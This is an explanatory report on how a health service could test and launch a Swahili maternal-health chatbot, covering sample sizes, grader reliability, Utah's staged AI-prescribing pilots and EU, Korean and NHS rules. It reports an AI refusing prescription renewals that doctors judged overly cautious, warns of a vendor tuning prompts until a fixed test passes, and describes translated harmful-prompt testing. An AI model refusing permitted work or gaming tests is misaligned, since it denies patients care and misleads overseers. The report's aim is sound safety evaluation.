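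The larger agency also has the legal authority to demand a manufacturer's data, inspect the factory and keep the drug off the market. Developers don't need approval from the institutes in the joint AI tests to sell a model. The smaller medicines agency can read the larger agency's reasoning, including its concerns, whereas a clinic usually gets a system card that the developer wrote.

AI testers have not reached the broad agreement that medicines agencies have on what evidence a manufacturer must provide. Kaiyom and colleagues cite a review that found 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which developers and researchers had used only 12 to evaluate leading models by March 2024. The rankings of December 2026 are easier to find and compare, but each still uses its own set of harms, attacks and scoring method.

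A medicine may not work equally well everywhere, so WHO's guidance on reliance expects the smaller agency to consider local differences, such as which diseases are common and whether the drug will survive in a hot, humid climate. The agency can concentrate on these because pharmacologists understand fairly well which differences matter. For language models, researchers still disagree about whether locally written prompts produce more harmful answers than translated ones, so a deployer cannot borrow the main assessment and add a short list of local checks with the same confidence.

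After a drug is approved, doctors report suspected side effects, and regulators tell one another when they restrict or withdraw it. But if a clinic in another district found that an AI model was missing signs of pre-eclampsia, the hypothetical health service would have no dependable way to hear about it.

Medicines regulators took decades to build this system, and a full approval system for AI models would struggle to keep up with new versions every few weeks. But health services could pool the work of testing in the same way without waiting for a regulator. East African countries already assess some medicines jointly, and Swahili is spoken in several of them. Their health ministries could maintain one private collection of Swahili messages about danger signs, run it on each new version of the few models that local firms use, and send the results to every district. They would need permanent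 funding, midwives to judge the answers, and contracts that let them publish bad results.

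## Running a small local test and launching in stages

Until ministries run a shared test of that kind, the hypothetical health service would have to write a small one itself. Two midwives with about four free afternoons each could read enough answers to find a common fault, such as the model missing one emergency in ten. They could not read enough to show that disasters are rare, so the service would also need a launch plan that limits the damage from faults the test misses.

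### Choosing the harms and writing the messages

The service should start with its own list of harms, because a borrowed test covers only the harms its writers thought of. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* compares this problem to that of the pulse oximeter, which estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood. Manufacturers had calibrated it mostly on light-skinned people. In 2020, researchers reported that it missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white ones. Testing it more carefully on the original group would not have exposed the fault.

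The chat line's list might have four entries: failing to send a woman with danger signs to a clinic, mishandling a hint of self-harm, refusing an ordinary question about bleeding or sex, and revealing private information to a relative who borrows the phone. Before anyone sees a result, the service should write down what counts as a failure and how many failures it will accept. Otherwise it will be tempted to accept whatever the model achieved.

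The midwives can then use calls they remember to write messages as women would send them, including misspellings and local words. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), the full report on the national institutes' ten-language test, recommends adapting prompts to each culture instead of translating them literally. For example, an English name left in a translated prompt turns it into mixed-language text. Having several writers also helps, because one midwife's messages will probably resemble each other.

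Each Swahili message should have an English version with the same facts. If the model fails on both, it probably lacks the medical knowledge or the right instructions. If it fails only in Swahili, the cause is more likely the language, and the remedy may be different. Grading every English answer would double the grading work. A service that cannot do that much could grade only the English versions of the Swahili messages the model failed on. This would help it choose a remedy, but not compare failure rates between the languages.

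A model may answer the same message well one time and badly the next. A message that draws a dangerous reply one time in five has an 80% chance of passing a single run, but an 11% chance of passing ten. The institutes repeated some tests in English and Japanese and found the results consistent enough to rely on one run. But Zhang and colleagues, who ran every request ten times, found more variation in low-resource languages. The midwives could grade one reply to most messages and ten replies to the few where a mistake could kill someone.

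They also need to check that the model understood the message. In *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) used software to check whether GPT-4o replied in the language of the prompt. It did so reliably in Swahili, but in Fon, Oromo, Tigrinya and several other languages it often failed or switched to English. This check is easy to run but limited, because a fluent Swahili reply can still answer the wrong question. The midwives should use a separate label for replies that don't address the message. In a test of harmful requests, a nonsensical reply may count as safe, but on the chat line it is a failure because it does not send the woman with a headache to a clinic.

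### How many messages are enough

Suppose the model fails on a share p of danger-sign messages. If the testers choose n messages independently, the chance that the model passes all of them is (1 − p) to the power n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If a test of 100 messages finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. The table gives the exact numbers for three targets and assumes that each answer takes two minutes to read.

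| To show a failure rate below | Messages, no failures | Messages, one failure allowed | Reading time for the clean test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 2 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 10 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 100 hours |

Allowing one failure makes the test longer but less likely to reject a good model. A model that fails on 0.1% of messages, a tenth of the 1% target, would pass the 299-message test only 74% of the time, but it would pass the 473-message test 92% of the time.

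The service cannot reach 299 by sending 30 messages ten times each. If the model always treats a given message the same way, the 300 answers contain information about only 30 messages, and the upper bound is about 10% instead of 1%. Real models fall somewhere in between. For n messages with m runs each, statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent messages as:

nm / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

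Here ρ measures how alike the runs of one message are, from 0 (no more alike than runs of different messages) to 1 (identical). With 30 messages, ten runs of each and ρ = 0.5, the 300 answers provide about as much information as single runs of 55 different messages, so the bound is roughly 5.5%. Ten slight rewordings of one message likewise provide less information than ten different messages.

The bound also applies only to messages like those in the test. If the midwives wrote clear descriptions of pre-eclampsia, a test with no failures would reveal little about answers to vague ones, and nothing about answers to messages about self-harm. The service could test 299 messages about danger signs and 59 about each of the other three harms. If both midwives read all the danger-sign answers and divided the rest between them, each would need about 13 hours.

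Even if the model answered all 299 test messages without a failure, it might still fail on nearly one danger-sign message in 100, so a chat line that received 1,000 of them a year could give dangerous advice to as many as ten women. Showing a failure rate below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 messages without a failure and 1,000 hours of reading for each midwife. The service has to limit such rare harm another way, such as by having ordinary software send a fixed warning whenever a message mentions bleeding, blurred vision or a severe headache.

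### A test on a home computer

The mechanical part of a test now takes little time and computing power. The trial described earlier took about two hours on a consumer Apple computer. Madhava Gaikwad, an independent researcher in Bengaluru, reported it in September 2026 in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*. Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to none of 75 English requests but to 35 of their 375 translations into Swahili and four other languages. The requests came from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful prompts. One small model translated them, and another, Llama Guard, labelled each answer safe or unsafe.

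The 4% upper bound for English is 3/75. For the other languages together, the 9.3% failure rate has a 95% range of about 7% to 13% if all 375 prompts are independent. But the prompts are the same 75 requests in five translations, so they have the same problem as repeated runs. If the five versions of a request always passed or failed together, the range would be about 5% to 18%. For Swahili alone, with eight failures in 75, the range is about 5% to 20%.

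The comparison with English is stronger than these ranges suggest because each request was tested in both languages. Eight requests failed in Swahili and none failed in English. If language made no difference, each of the eight would have been just as likely to fail only in English, and the chance of all eight failing only in Swahili would be one in 2⁸, or one in 256. A service that found only one failure in Swahili and none in English would have learned almost nothing about the difference between the languages.

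Gaikwad calls the experiment an "existence proof" because it shows a gap between English and the other languages but not its cause. Bad translations, labelling mistakes, too little training data and cultural differences could all contribute. He partly checked the translations by keeping only prompts on which two translation systems agreed reasonably well, and each language's rate changed by at most 2.4 percentage points. He did not check Llama Guard's labels in the same way. Six of the seven unsafe answers in Yoruba came from a group of 25 prompts, and no Yoruba speaker had read them.

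He also suggests treating the rates as a lower bound, since prompts written by local people might expose more failures. This is uncertain because studies of localised prompts have had conflicting results.

The hypothetical health service's IT officer could copy the procedure, using the midwives in place of the translation model and Llama Guard. The service would also need different prompts, because HarmBench does not test whether a model recognises pre-eclampsia.

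### People and grader models

A grader model can read thousands of answers overnight, but its reliability varies by language. In the ten-language test by Vij and colleagues, a grader's labels differed from those of human reviewers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. Disagreement was 5% or less in the other four languages, including Swahili. These lower rates are only mildly reassuring, because Swahili was among the worst languages for graders in the institutes' later test of AI agents.

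The grader's most common mistake made models look safer than they were. The grader often labelled answers acceptable when they began with a warning and then gave harmful content. In one example, a user asked about running a DNA test on a named man's hair. The model advised consulting a lawyer but also explained what condition the hair had to be in. The chat line could similarly call a severe headache in pregnancy "potentially serious" and then recommend water and rest.

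A grader that misses failures also makes a clean result weaker evidence. If it catches only a share s of the dangerous answers, the upper bound on their rate after a clean result on n messages is 3/(s × n). With 299 messages and a grader that catches 70%, the bound rises from 1% to about 1.4%. The service can estimate s only by having people read some of the answers, including some that the grader passed.

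Zhang and colleagues report better results for a stronger grader, GPT-5.2, which agreed with two human evaluators on 93% to 97% of 300 answers. But native speakers helped only with Chinese, Thai and Bengali. For the other languages, including Swahili, the evaluators relied on Google Translate, so they could have missed the same local meanings as the grader.

People make mistakes too. Some of the institutes' reviewers changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again, and most languages had few reviewers to check one another's work. The two midwives should grade without seeing each other's marks, then discuss their disagreements. If they still cannot agree on whether a reply is dangerous, the service should count it as a failure.

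If machine translation garbles a harmful request in a test, the model may reply with harmless nonsense, which hides a weakness that a real speaker would find. Azime and colleagues warn that languages with poor translation are therefore prone to undiscovered safety problems. They cite scores on a 100-point scale that measures how closely a translation matches a human one. The best of three models averaged 46 and 32 for the two directions of translation in African languages, compared with 66 and 57 in western, northern and southern Europe.

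Swahili is an exception. It had the best translation results of the 14 African languages in another of the report's comparisons, and Azime and colleagues place it among 15 languages that are "fully ready" to be included in AI safety tests, based on available text, translation quality, number of speakers and national AI policy. A supplier would be misusing that label if it quoted it as evidence that its Swahili chatbot was safe.

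Machine translation that is good on average can still get individual prompts wrong. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, translation had little effect overall, but native speakers confirmed that severe mistranslations caused some of the most extreme results. If the health service uses machine translation for any prompts, a midwife should read each of them before the test begins.

### Utah's staged launch

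A deployer can limit the harm from undiscovered faults by starting with few users and close supervision. In October 2026, Utah let the company Nolla Health begin a one-year pilot in which an AI prescribes acne treatments to adults. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the AI can choose only from preapproved treatments. It offers no oral medicines and does not treat severe acne.

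ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) quotes the company's description of the three-stage launch. For the first 100 patients, two doctors independently approve each prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, with up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the third, a doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, as well as every case that involves a side effect or that the AI passes to a clinician.

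Other accounts differ on the details. ASCO AI in Oncology reports daily reviews in the second stage and weekly reviews of a sample in the third. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the second stage covers about 500 patients in addition to the first 100.

The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement between the AI and the doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The company therefore has to show results before it reduces supervision.

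If 500 patients had no serious adverse events, the 95% upper bound on the rate would be 3/500, or 0.6%, which is about one patient in 170. The true rate is probably far lower, but the main reason to think so is doctors' long experience with acne creams. The pilot itself could easily miss a rare problem, since a serious harm that affected one patient in 2,000 would have a 78% chance of not appearing among 500. The bound also holds only if the company hears about every serious event, and it applies only to patients and treatments like those in the pilot.

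The 95% agreement rule would be a poor test for the hypothetical chat line. If 20 of every 1,000 conversations concern an emergency, a model that told every woman to stay at home would agree with the midwives 98% of the time. Five hundred conversations would include only about ten emergencies. Even if the model handled all ten correctly, the upper bound on its failure rate in emergencies would be 26%. Collecting 299 emergencies would take about 15,000 real conversations, so the service needs its written danger-sign messages before launch.

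An earlier Utah pilot shows how slow a staged launch can be. In January 2026, the state agreed to let the company Doctronic use AI to renew existing prescriptions. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a plan for doctors to check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot was still in its first stage after seven months.

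In the first five months, Doctronic's doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. A second doctor reviewed the cases the first had not approved, and in 97% of all cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. The 91% is the more conservative figure, because the second review could only raise the result. The doctors also judged 31% of the AI's refusals overly cautious, and the company told Fierce Healthcare it could adjust the system to approve more renewals. If it did, the earlier results would no longer apply to the system in use.

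In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's suspension, complaining that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after the fact. News From The States reported that the state refused because a doctor still had to approve every renewal. The state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but outside testers had found possible weaknesses under deliberate attack. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said in a status update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it needed more time before drawing firm conclusions.

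The hypothetical chat line could use Utah's first stage almost unchanged. It would open only during the day, and a midwife would approve every reply to the first 100 women. The second stage needs more care because a woman with pre-eclampsia may die before morning, whereas a patient can stop using an unsuitable acne cream when a doctor spots the mistake a week later. The chat line could answer ordinary questions directly and have a midwife read the replies the next day, but any message with a possible danger sign should still go to a person at once or trigger the fixed warning.

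Reading a sample of conversations is a weak safeguard against rare harm. If one dangerous reply goes out each month and a midwife reads a random 10% of conversations, she has a 10% chance of seeing it that month. The service also needs to learn about harm from the clinics, where staff could ask every woman who arrives late with danger signs whether she used the chat line. The service should not expect the developer to find out on its own. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* points out that public databases of AI incidents draw mostly on English-language news, so harm to Swahili speakers may never appear in them.

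### When a check fails

Suppose the chat line gives dangerous replies to nine of the 299 danger-sign messages, far more than the service decided to accept. The service could limit the topics, translate through English, add human review, try another model or abandon the launch. The English versions of the nine messages will help it choose.

Limiting the topics is often the easiest remedy. Nolla's system is easier to supervise because it treats one condition with a short list of medicines, though the pilot has no published results yet. The chat line might answer questions about appointments, diet and vaccinations, and send everything else to a midwife. This works only if the software recognises which messages to send on. If it recognised emergencies at the same rate as the maternal-health service in India, 86.7%, the model would still reply to about 13 in every 100.

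If the model failed only in Swahili, the software firm could translate each message into English, have the model answer in English and translate the reply back. The evidence that this would help is indirect. On seven tasks that Azime and colleagues compared, GPT-4.1 averaged 81 out of 100 in English and 67 in African languages, while the smaller open-weight model Gemma 3 27B averaged about 80 and 53. A firm using a small model may therefore gain more from translation.

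Translation also adds two chances for error, and it can lose slang and euphemisms, which may be the only sign that a woman is thinking of harming herself. The Grok results also showed that English is not always safer. The firm should treat the translated version as a new product and put it through the whole test.

Human review has better evidence behind it, since clinicians in the Nairobi trial could reject the tool's occasional unsafe advice. But at two minutes per reply, reviewing 1,000 messages a month would take a midwife about 33 hours, and the chat line could not answer at night unless someone was on duty. Reviewers may also start to skim after a long run of good replies. The service could check for this by occasionally inserting a reply it knows is wrong and seeing whether the midwife stops it.

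Another model may be better, since the two in the institutes' test performed very differently in Swahili. Switching suits a service whose software firm can change models easily, but the old model's results will not apply to the new one.

After any change, the service needs new messages for the next test. If the software firm adjusts the system prompt until the model passes the original 299, the result shows only that the model can handle those messages. The midwives could write twice as many messages as they need and hide half from the firm. Even with new messages, repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely. A model that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing any one test of 299 new messages, but a 23% chance of passing at least one of five such tests. The service should therefore decide in advance how many attempts it will allow.

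If the attempts run out, the hypothetical health service should not launch the chat line, just as RobotCorp's team held back its coding agent. The service would still have the midwives' list of danger signs in the words local women use. It could print the list for every antenatal visit and spend the chat line's budget on a midwife to answer the phone at night.

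## What the law requires of developers and deployers

So far, the hypothetical health service has had to ask the developer and the software firm for evidence as a favour. In some places the law entitles a deployer or its supplier to such evidence, and South Korea lets some deployers count part of the developer's safety work as their own. None of the three sets of rules in the table applies to a health service in East Africa, but a developer that has written a document for European customers could easily send it to African ones.

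| | What the developer or manufacturer must hand over | What the deployer must do itself | Does the developer's compliance count as the deployer's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act | Documentation of the model, to firms that build products on it | Follow the instructions for high-risk systems, oversee them and monitor them (from December 2027 at the earliest) | No, but the deployer need not repeat the product maker's assessment |
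| South Korea: AI Basic Act | Records of how it has dealt with risks | Human supervision and record-keeping for high-impact uses | In part, if the deployer has not materially changed the system |
| England: two NHS standards | The manufacturer's clinical safety case report | A safety case for its own use of each product | No |

### What EU developers must tell their customers

Under Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must give firms that build products on it enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. Annex XII lists the minimum, including the tasks the model is suited to, its acceptable-use policy, its size and licence, the technical requirements for connecting it to other software, and the type and origin of its training data. The list does not include safety test results. A software firm could argue that it needs a failure rate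 for its users' language to understand the model's limitations, but nothing in the annex explicitly entitles it to one.

Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice written by independent experts. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code as voluntary and lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. Meta and Alibaba, which make the Llama and Qwen models, are not listed, so they would have to show compliance another way. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories should normally send a firm the documentation within 14 days of a request. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they are among the most advanced. A firm that runs a small open-weight model may therefore have no right to any documentation, and a clinic that only uses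 the finished product has to ask the firm for documentation.

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules in August 2026, as 이 and 남 (2026) reported in *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수"*.

Developers of the most advanced models must produce much more evidence, but mostly for the regulator. The code's safety chapter, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires them to assess at least four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They send a full Model Report to the Commission's AI Office. The chapter suggests that developers can show a test predicts real behaviour by, for example, documenting how the test environment differs from real use. Deployers would want to see that comparison, but the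 public receives at most a summary, from which the developer may remove sensitive details.

The same chapter requires developers to tell customers and users about any direct channel for reporting serious incidents. A developer that learns its model was involved in a death must inform the AI Office within ten days. A European clinic whose chat line missed a case of pre-eclampsia could report it through such a channel, but the chapter does not require anyone to warn other clinics that use the same model.

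### Who becomes responsible for the product

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts emergency patients by urgency. A firm that builds such a system on someone else's model is the system's provider. It must assess the whole product and write instructions for its use.

Under Article 25, another organisation can take over the provider's duties by putting its own name on a high-risk system, by substantially modifying one, or by changing the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A modification is substantial if the provider's original assessment did not foresee it and it affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. If a European hospital bought a general office chatbot and used it to decide which patients need urgent care, the hospital would become the provider of a high-risk system, with duties meant for a manufacturer. The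 chatbot's original provider would have to give the hospital information and reasonable technical help. If that provider had clearly ruled out turning the chatbot into a high-risk system, for example in its terms of service, it would not have to help, but the hospital would still have the duties.

A deployer that keeps to the intended use has lighter duties under Article 26. It must follow the instructions, give trained people the authority to oversee the system, and check that any input data it controls suit the purpose. It must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, suspend use if it finds a serious risk, and report serious incidents. The deployer can rely on the provider's assessment without repeating it, but only for uses the instructions cover. If the instructions cover only German, a clinic could not rely on the assessment when offering the system to Turkish-speaking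 patients.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses the Act itself lists, such as emergency triage and recruitment. The later date applies to AI in products other EU safety laws already cover. Either date might apply to a European version of the chat line, depending on whether it counted as triage software or a medical device.

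### When one model's result covers another

The code's safety chapter also lets a developer apply a result from a reference model to a new model, by treating the new one as "similarly safe or safer" with regard to a particular risk. The developer then does not have to bring in outside evaluators for that risk or publish a summary of the new model's report.

The developer must first have a suitable reference model. Normally this is a model that has passed the full assessment, with a report to the AI Office, but any model on the market before the code's publication in July 2025 can also qualify. The developer must also know the reference model well. Under the code, the developer is presumed to know its own models well, but for another company's model it needs all the information that a full assessment would require, including the parameters. Finally, there must be no other good reason to think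 that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

The comparison itself has three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on quick tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. The code allows a negligible margin of error, and minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
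- The developer knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially raise the risk.

The developer must leave a safety margin for measurement errors and missing information. If the reference model later no longer qualifies as one, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

The rule suits inability arguments best, because a model that can do no more than its predecessor should not be much better at building a weapon. It gives less assurance about safeguards, because refusals sometimes collapsed in Kadadekar's tests of compressed models even though general quality held steady. A developer that had not tested refusals would not know of any difference. The six-month period is also long for this industry. Anthropic announced the successor to Fable 5.1 after ten weeks, so a model could be obsolete before its developer had to finish assessing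 it.

The test of ability works in the wrong direction for ordinary mistakes, because a less capable model will probably make more of them. If the hypothetical chat line's software firm replaced the model, the health service could likewise compare the new model with the old one, but it would need the new one to do at least as well on Swahili danger signs.

### South Korea's shortcut for deployers

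South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, requires both developers and deployers of high-impact AI to manage risks, explain the system's outputs, protect users, supervise the system and keep records. High-impact AI includes some uses in healthcare, hiring and lending. Eichen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes a provision in the accompanying decree that lets deployers rely on some of the developer's measures. If the developer has already taken the required measures on risk management, explanation or user protection, and the deployer has not materially modified the system, the deployer may adopt those measures and the law treats it as compliant. The deployer must still supervise the system and keep its own records.

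The draft decree of September 2025, summarised in Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, already contained the provision. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* criticised that draft for prioritising industrial promotion over regulation so heavily that the law's regulatory functions became largely symbolic.

The government's guidance does not define what it means to "adopt" the developer's measures, and how much the shortcut weakens the law depends on that definition. Eichen thinks a deployer must build the measures into its own procedures and add whatever its own setting requires. This reading fits the guidance on user protection, in which the government asks deployers to test the system where it is actually used. If filing the developer's documents were enough, nobody would have to run that test, and a clinic could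 comply without knowing whether the system interpreted its patients correctly.

In many cases, the "developer" whose work a deployer can adopt will not have trained the model. Under the guidance, a company that integrates a general-purpose model into a high-impact system becomes a developer itself. If the hypothetical chat line were in Korea and counted as high-impact, the health service could adopt the software firm's measures, but the firm would have to take its own measures for a model it did not train and probably could not fully test.

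Human review also affects whether the law treats a system as high-impact. The law generally does not if a person with proper authority actually examines each output and makes the decision, though the status of medical devices depends on a separate classification. A Korean chat line might therefore be exempt from these rules while midwives approved every reply, but become subject to them once it started answering by itself. A deployer planning a staged launch would need to check its legal position before each stage.

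Enforcement is light for now. According to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), the ministry is allowing a grace period of at least a year and will investigate only in exceptional cases, such as a death. Eichen reports that the ministry can still issue corrective orders during that period. Fines under the Act are capped at 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. In November, 김 (2026) reported in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* the lawyer Kang Ji-won's criticism that it is still unclear who bears which duties, and that the law lacks adequate procedures for compensating people if an AI system acting on its own causes an accident.

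### England's two safety cases

England has required two safety cases for health software for more than a decade. The DCB0129 standard requires the manufacturer to identify how its product could harm patients and show how it has reduced those risks. Another standard, DCB0160, requires each NHS organisation to do the same for its own use of the product. Both have legal force under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. A manufacturer can use one safety case for all its customers, but a hospital cannot reuse another hospital's. The manufacturer and the NHS organisation must each have a clinical safety officer, a clinician trained in digital safety, to oversee the work.

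The two documents connect through transferred risk controls, the standards' term for precautions that the manufacturer leaves to the customer. Shahidipour (2026), in *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971*, explains that the manufacturer must share its safety case report, including these controls, with the NHS organisation. For the hypothetical chat line, the software firm's report might state that a midwife must be on duty whenever the line is open. The health service would know without running any tests whether it could meet that condition.

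The standards do not apply to software, including AI products, that counts as a medical device in its own right and is not part of a wider health IT system. The manufacturer of such a device follows the international standard ISO 14971 and must tell customers about the remaining risks, but need not show them its full risk file. A standalone symptom checker could therefore come with less evidence than a drug-interaction checker inside a hospital's prescribing system.

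### How often the NHS has both

No public body tracks whether NHS organisations comply with clinical safety standards. For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues sent freedom-of-information requests to 239 NHS organisations in early 2025. Of these, 204 replied and 178 reported how many digital products they used, for a total of 14,747 deployments. This total counts a product once for each organisation that used it, because each organisation needs its own safety case.

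Not everyone who counted their products could say which had safety cases, so the main results cover fewer deployments:

| Safety cases on record | Share of deployments | Deployments with data |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 17.3% | 9,292 |
| Manufacturer's only | 8.7% | 8,560 |
| NHS organisation's only | 4.6% | 9,014 |
| Neither | 70.1% | 8,536 |

In the median organisation, 25.6% of products had both safety cases. The share across all deployments was lower, at 17.3%, which suggests that organisations with many products documented a smaller proportion of them. The researchers counted 5,982 products without any assurance and extrapolated to more than 10,000 by assuming that the remaining deployments were similar.

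About three-quarters of deployments had no manufacturer's safety case on record, almost as many as lacked the hospital's own, although a hospital only has to ask the manufacturer for it. One organisation said that it did not request the document when buying software because suppliers "should provide this by default", and that it kept no record of whether they had. A deployer therefore gains little from a legal right to the developer's evidence unless someone there is responsible for requesting it.

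These were mostly ordinary digital products, so the percentages don't measure anything specific to language models. They are still the best available evidence of what happens when a law requires safety cases from both developers and deployers.

### Missing paperwork and actual harm

Oskrochi and colleagues measured documentation and did not measure injuries. A hospital with no file for a product may have assessed it carefully and lost the file, or may have used it safely for years without ever assessing it. Organisations also disagreed about which products the standards cover. Some large trusts reported three products and one reported 1,115. An organisation that counted only its five main record systems would look very different in the results from one that counted everything.

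A national council of clinical safety officers has argued that systems that have run for years without trouble probably carry less risk. Oskrochi and colleagues reply that software faults can stay hidden for a long time. A fault in England's breast-screening system went undiscovered for nine years and affected 122,000 women. An error in a tool for estimating heart-disease risk lasted seven years and affected at least 260,000 people. These cases show that years without reported trouble are weak evidence of safety. They do not show that a safety case would have caught the faults, and Oskrochi and colleagues did not compare harm between products with and without safety cases.

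A complete file is no guarantee either. The researchers describe safety cases that were barely altered templates, that nobody updated after the system changed, or that one organisation had copied whole from another. A copied safety case passes a check that only counts documents, but it describes another hospital's staff, patients and procedures.

One of the researchers owns a consultancy that sells clinical safety services to the NHS and its suppliers, and another works there. The remedies they propose would create more of this work, so there is more reason for caution about them than about the counts, which came from the NHS organisations themselves.

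### Staff, enforcement and the review

The median hospital or community trust in the study used 49 products. If a clinical safety officer needed four working days to assess each one, assessing them all once would take 196 working days, most of a working year, and any major update could require another review. These officers typically qualify after 9 to 12 hours of training, much of it online. Ben Jeeves, who chairs the officers' council, called the findings "alarming but not surprising" in Digital Health News' *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance* and warned that the gap will remain unless staffing grows with the number of products.

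Full compliance is possible, at least on paper, since thirteen organisations reported having both safety cases for every product they used, and the largest of them had 50 products. But organisations that do nothing face little pressure to change, because each is responsible for checking its own compliance. They may face consequences only after a patient is hurt, when a claimant's lawyers could cite the missing safety case as evidence of recklessness.

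When the study appeared in 2025, NHS England was reviewing both standards, partly because of AI. In April 2026, Shahidipour still described them as mandatory. Oskrochi and colleagues want the new versions to include outside enforcement, more support for safety officers and a central database of manufacturers' safety cases, preferably open to the public. They also want hospitals to share their own assessments and warn one another about incidents. Sharing would help small organisations most, but it could also encourage the copying that Oskrochi and colleagues criticise. If the hypothetical health service received another district's safety case for the same chat line, it could reuse the list of hazards, but it would still have to check whether its own midwives were on duty during the hours assumed in that safety case.

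## What a portable safety case would have to contain

A safety case copied from another district would describe different midwives, but the hypothetical health service still needs a way to build on other people's work. Companies that make parts for railways, cars and factories have long supplied documents that a buyer can use in the safety case for a larger system, without repeating the manufacturer's tests.

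### Three levels in railway signalling

Suppose a manufacturer makes axle counters, devices that detect whether a train is still on a stretch of track by counting the wheels that enter and leave. In European rail signalling, engineers divide the safety argument for such equipment into three levels:

- A generic product safety case covers the device, whoever buys it.
- A generic application safety case covers a class of uses, such as a standard design for level crossings that includes the device.
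- A specific application safety case covers one installation, such as the crossing in a particular village.

Application conditions connect the levels. They must hold for the safety claim to be true, but the writer of the safety case cannot guarantee them. For example, an axle counter may lose its count after a power cut. If someone resets it to zero while a train is on the track, the signals will treat the track as empty. The manufacturer cannot prevent this, so it might set the condition that staff check the track before a reset. The designer of the level crossing could meet the condition with extra equipment or pass it on as a written procedure. If the designer passes it on, the railway that runs the crossing would have to show that its staff know and follow the procedure, because it cannot pass the condition to anyone else.

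CENELEC's *EN 50129* (2026), the European standard for signalling electronics, is meant to let railways share the general part of this work. Its 2024 draft defines "cross-acceptance" as the status of a product that one authority has accepted and others can accept without further assessment. Cross-acceptance applies to generic products and generic applications, but not to individual installations.

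Ireland's Commission for Railway Regulation makes the same distinction. Its *Checklist for evaluation of a Project Safety Case* allows applicants to refer to generic safety cases to avoid repeating work, but only a safety case for the specific project can support permission to put the equipment into service. The applicant must identify the equipment precisely, including version numbers and modifications, and state the assumptions and caveats in every chapter. If a section does not apply, the applicant must keep its heading and briefly explain why. Readers can then tell whether a subject was irrelevant or forgotten, which they often cannot do with a system card.

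In these terms, the developer of a language model makes the generic product. A software firm that sells maternal-health chat lines to several districts makes the generic application, and the hypothetical health service runs the specific application. DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro was closest to a specific application case, for internal use at Google. RobotCorp tried to use it as a generic product case and failed.

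### Parts for cars and factories

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for electronic safety, has a procedure for a "safety element out of context", a part that a supplier develops without a particular vehicle in mind. The supplier writes down what it assumes about the vehicle and designs the part to be safe under those assumptions. The carmaker must check each assumption against the real vehicle. For example, a chip supplier might assume that a separate circuit will cut power to the motor within 10 milliseconds if the chip stops responding. If the carmaker's circuit takes 50 milliseconds, the supplier's argument does not hold for that car until someone changes the design or shows that 50 milliseconds is fast enough.

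Under IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, the supplier of a compliant part provides a safety manual. It describes how the part can fail, how often, and what the buyer must do to keep it safe. Some of these duties directly affect the failure rate. For a device that rarely has to act, such as a valve that shuts off gas in an emergency, engineers estimate the probability that it will fail when needed as roughly:

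PFD ≈ λT / 2

Here λ is the rate of dangerous faults that nobody would notice in normal operation, and T is the time between full tests. The 2 is there because a fault arises, on average, halfway between two tests. If λ were two in ten million per hour (an invented figure), a factory that tests the valve every year (8,760 hours) could expect it to fail about 0.09% of the time it is needed. One that tests it every five years could expect about 0.44%. The valves are identical, and the second factory can calculate its higher risk from the manual without testing any valves.

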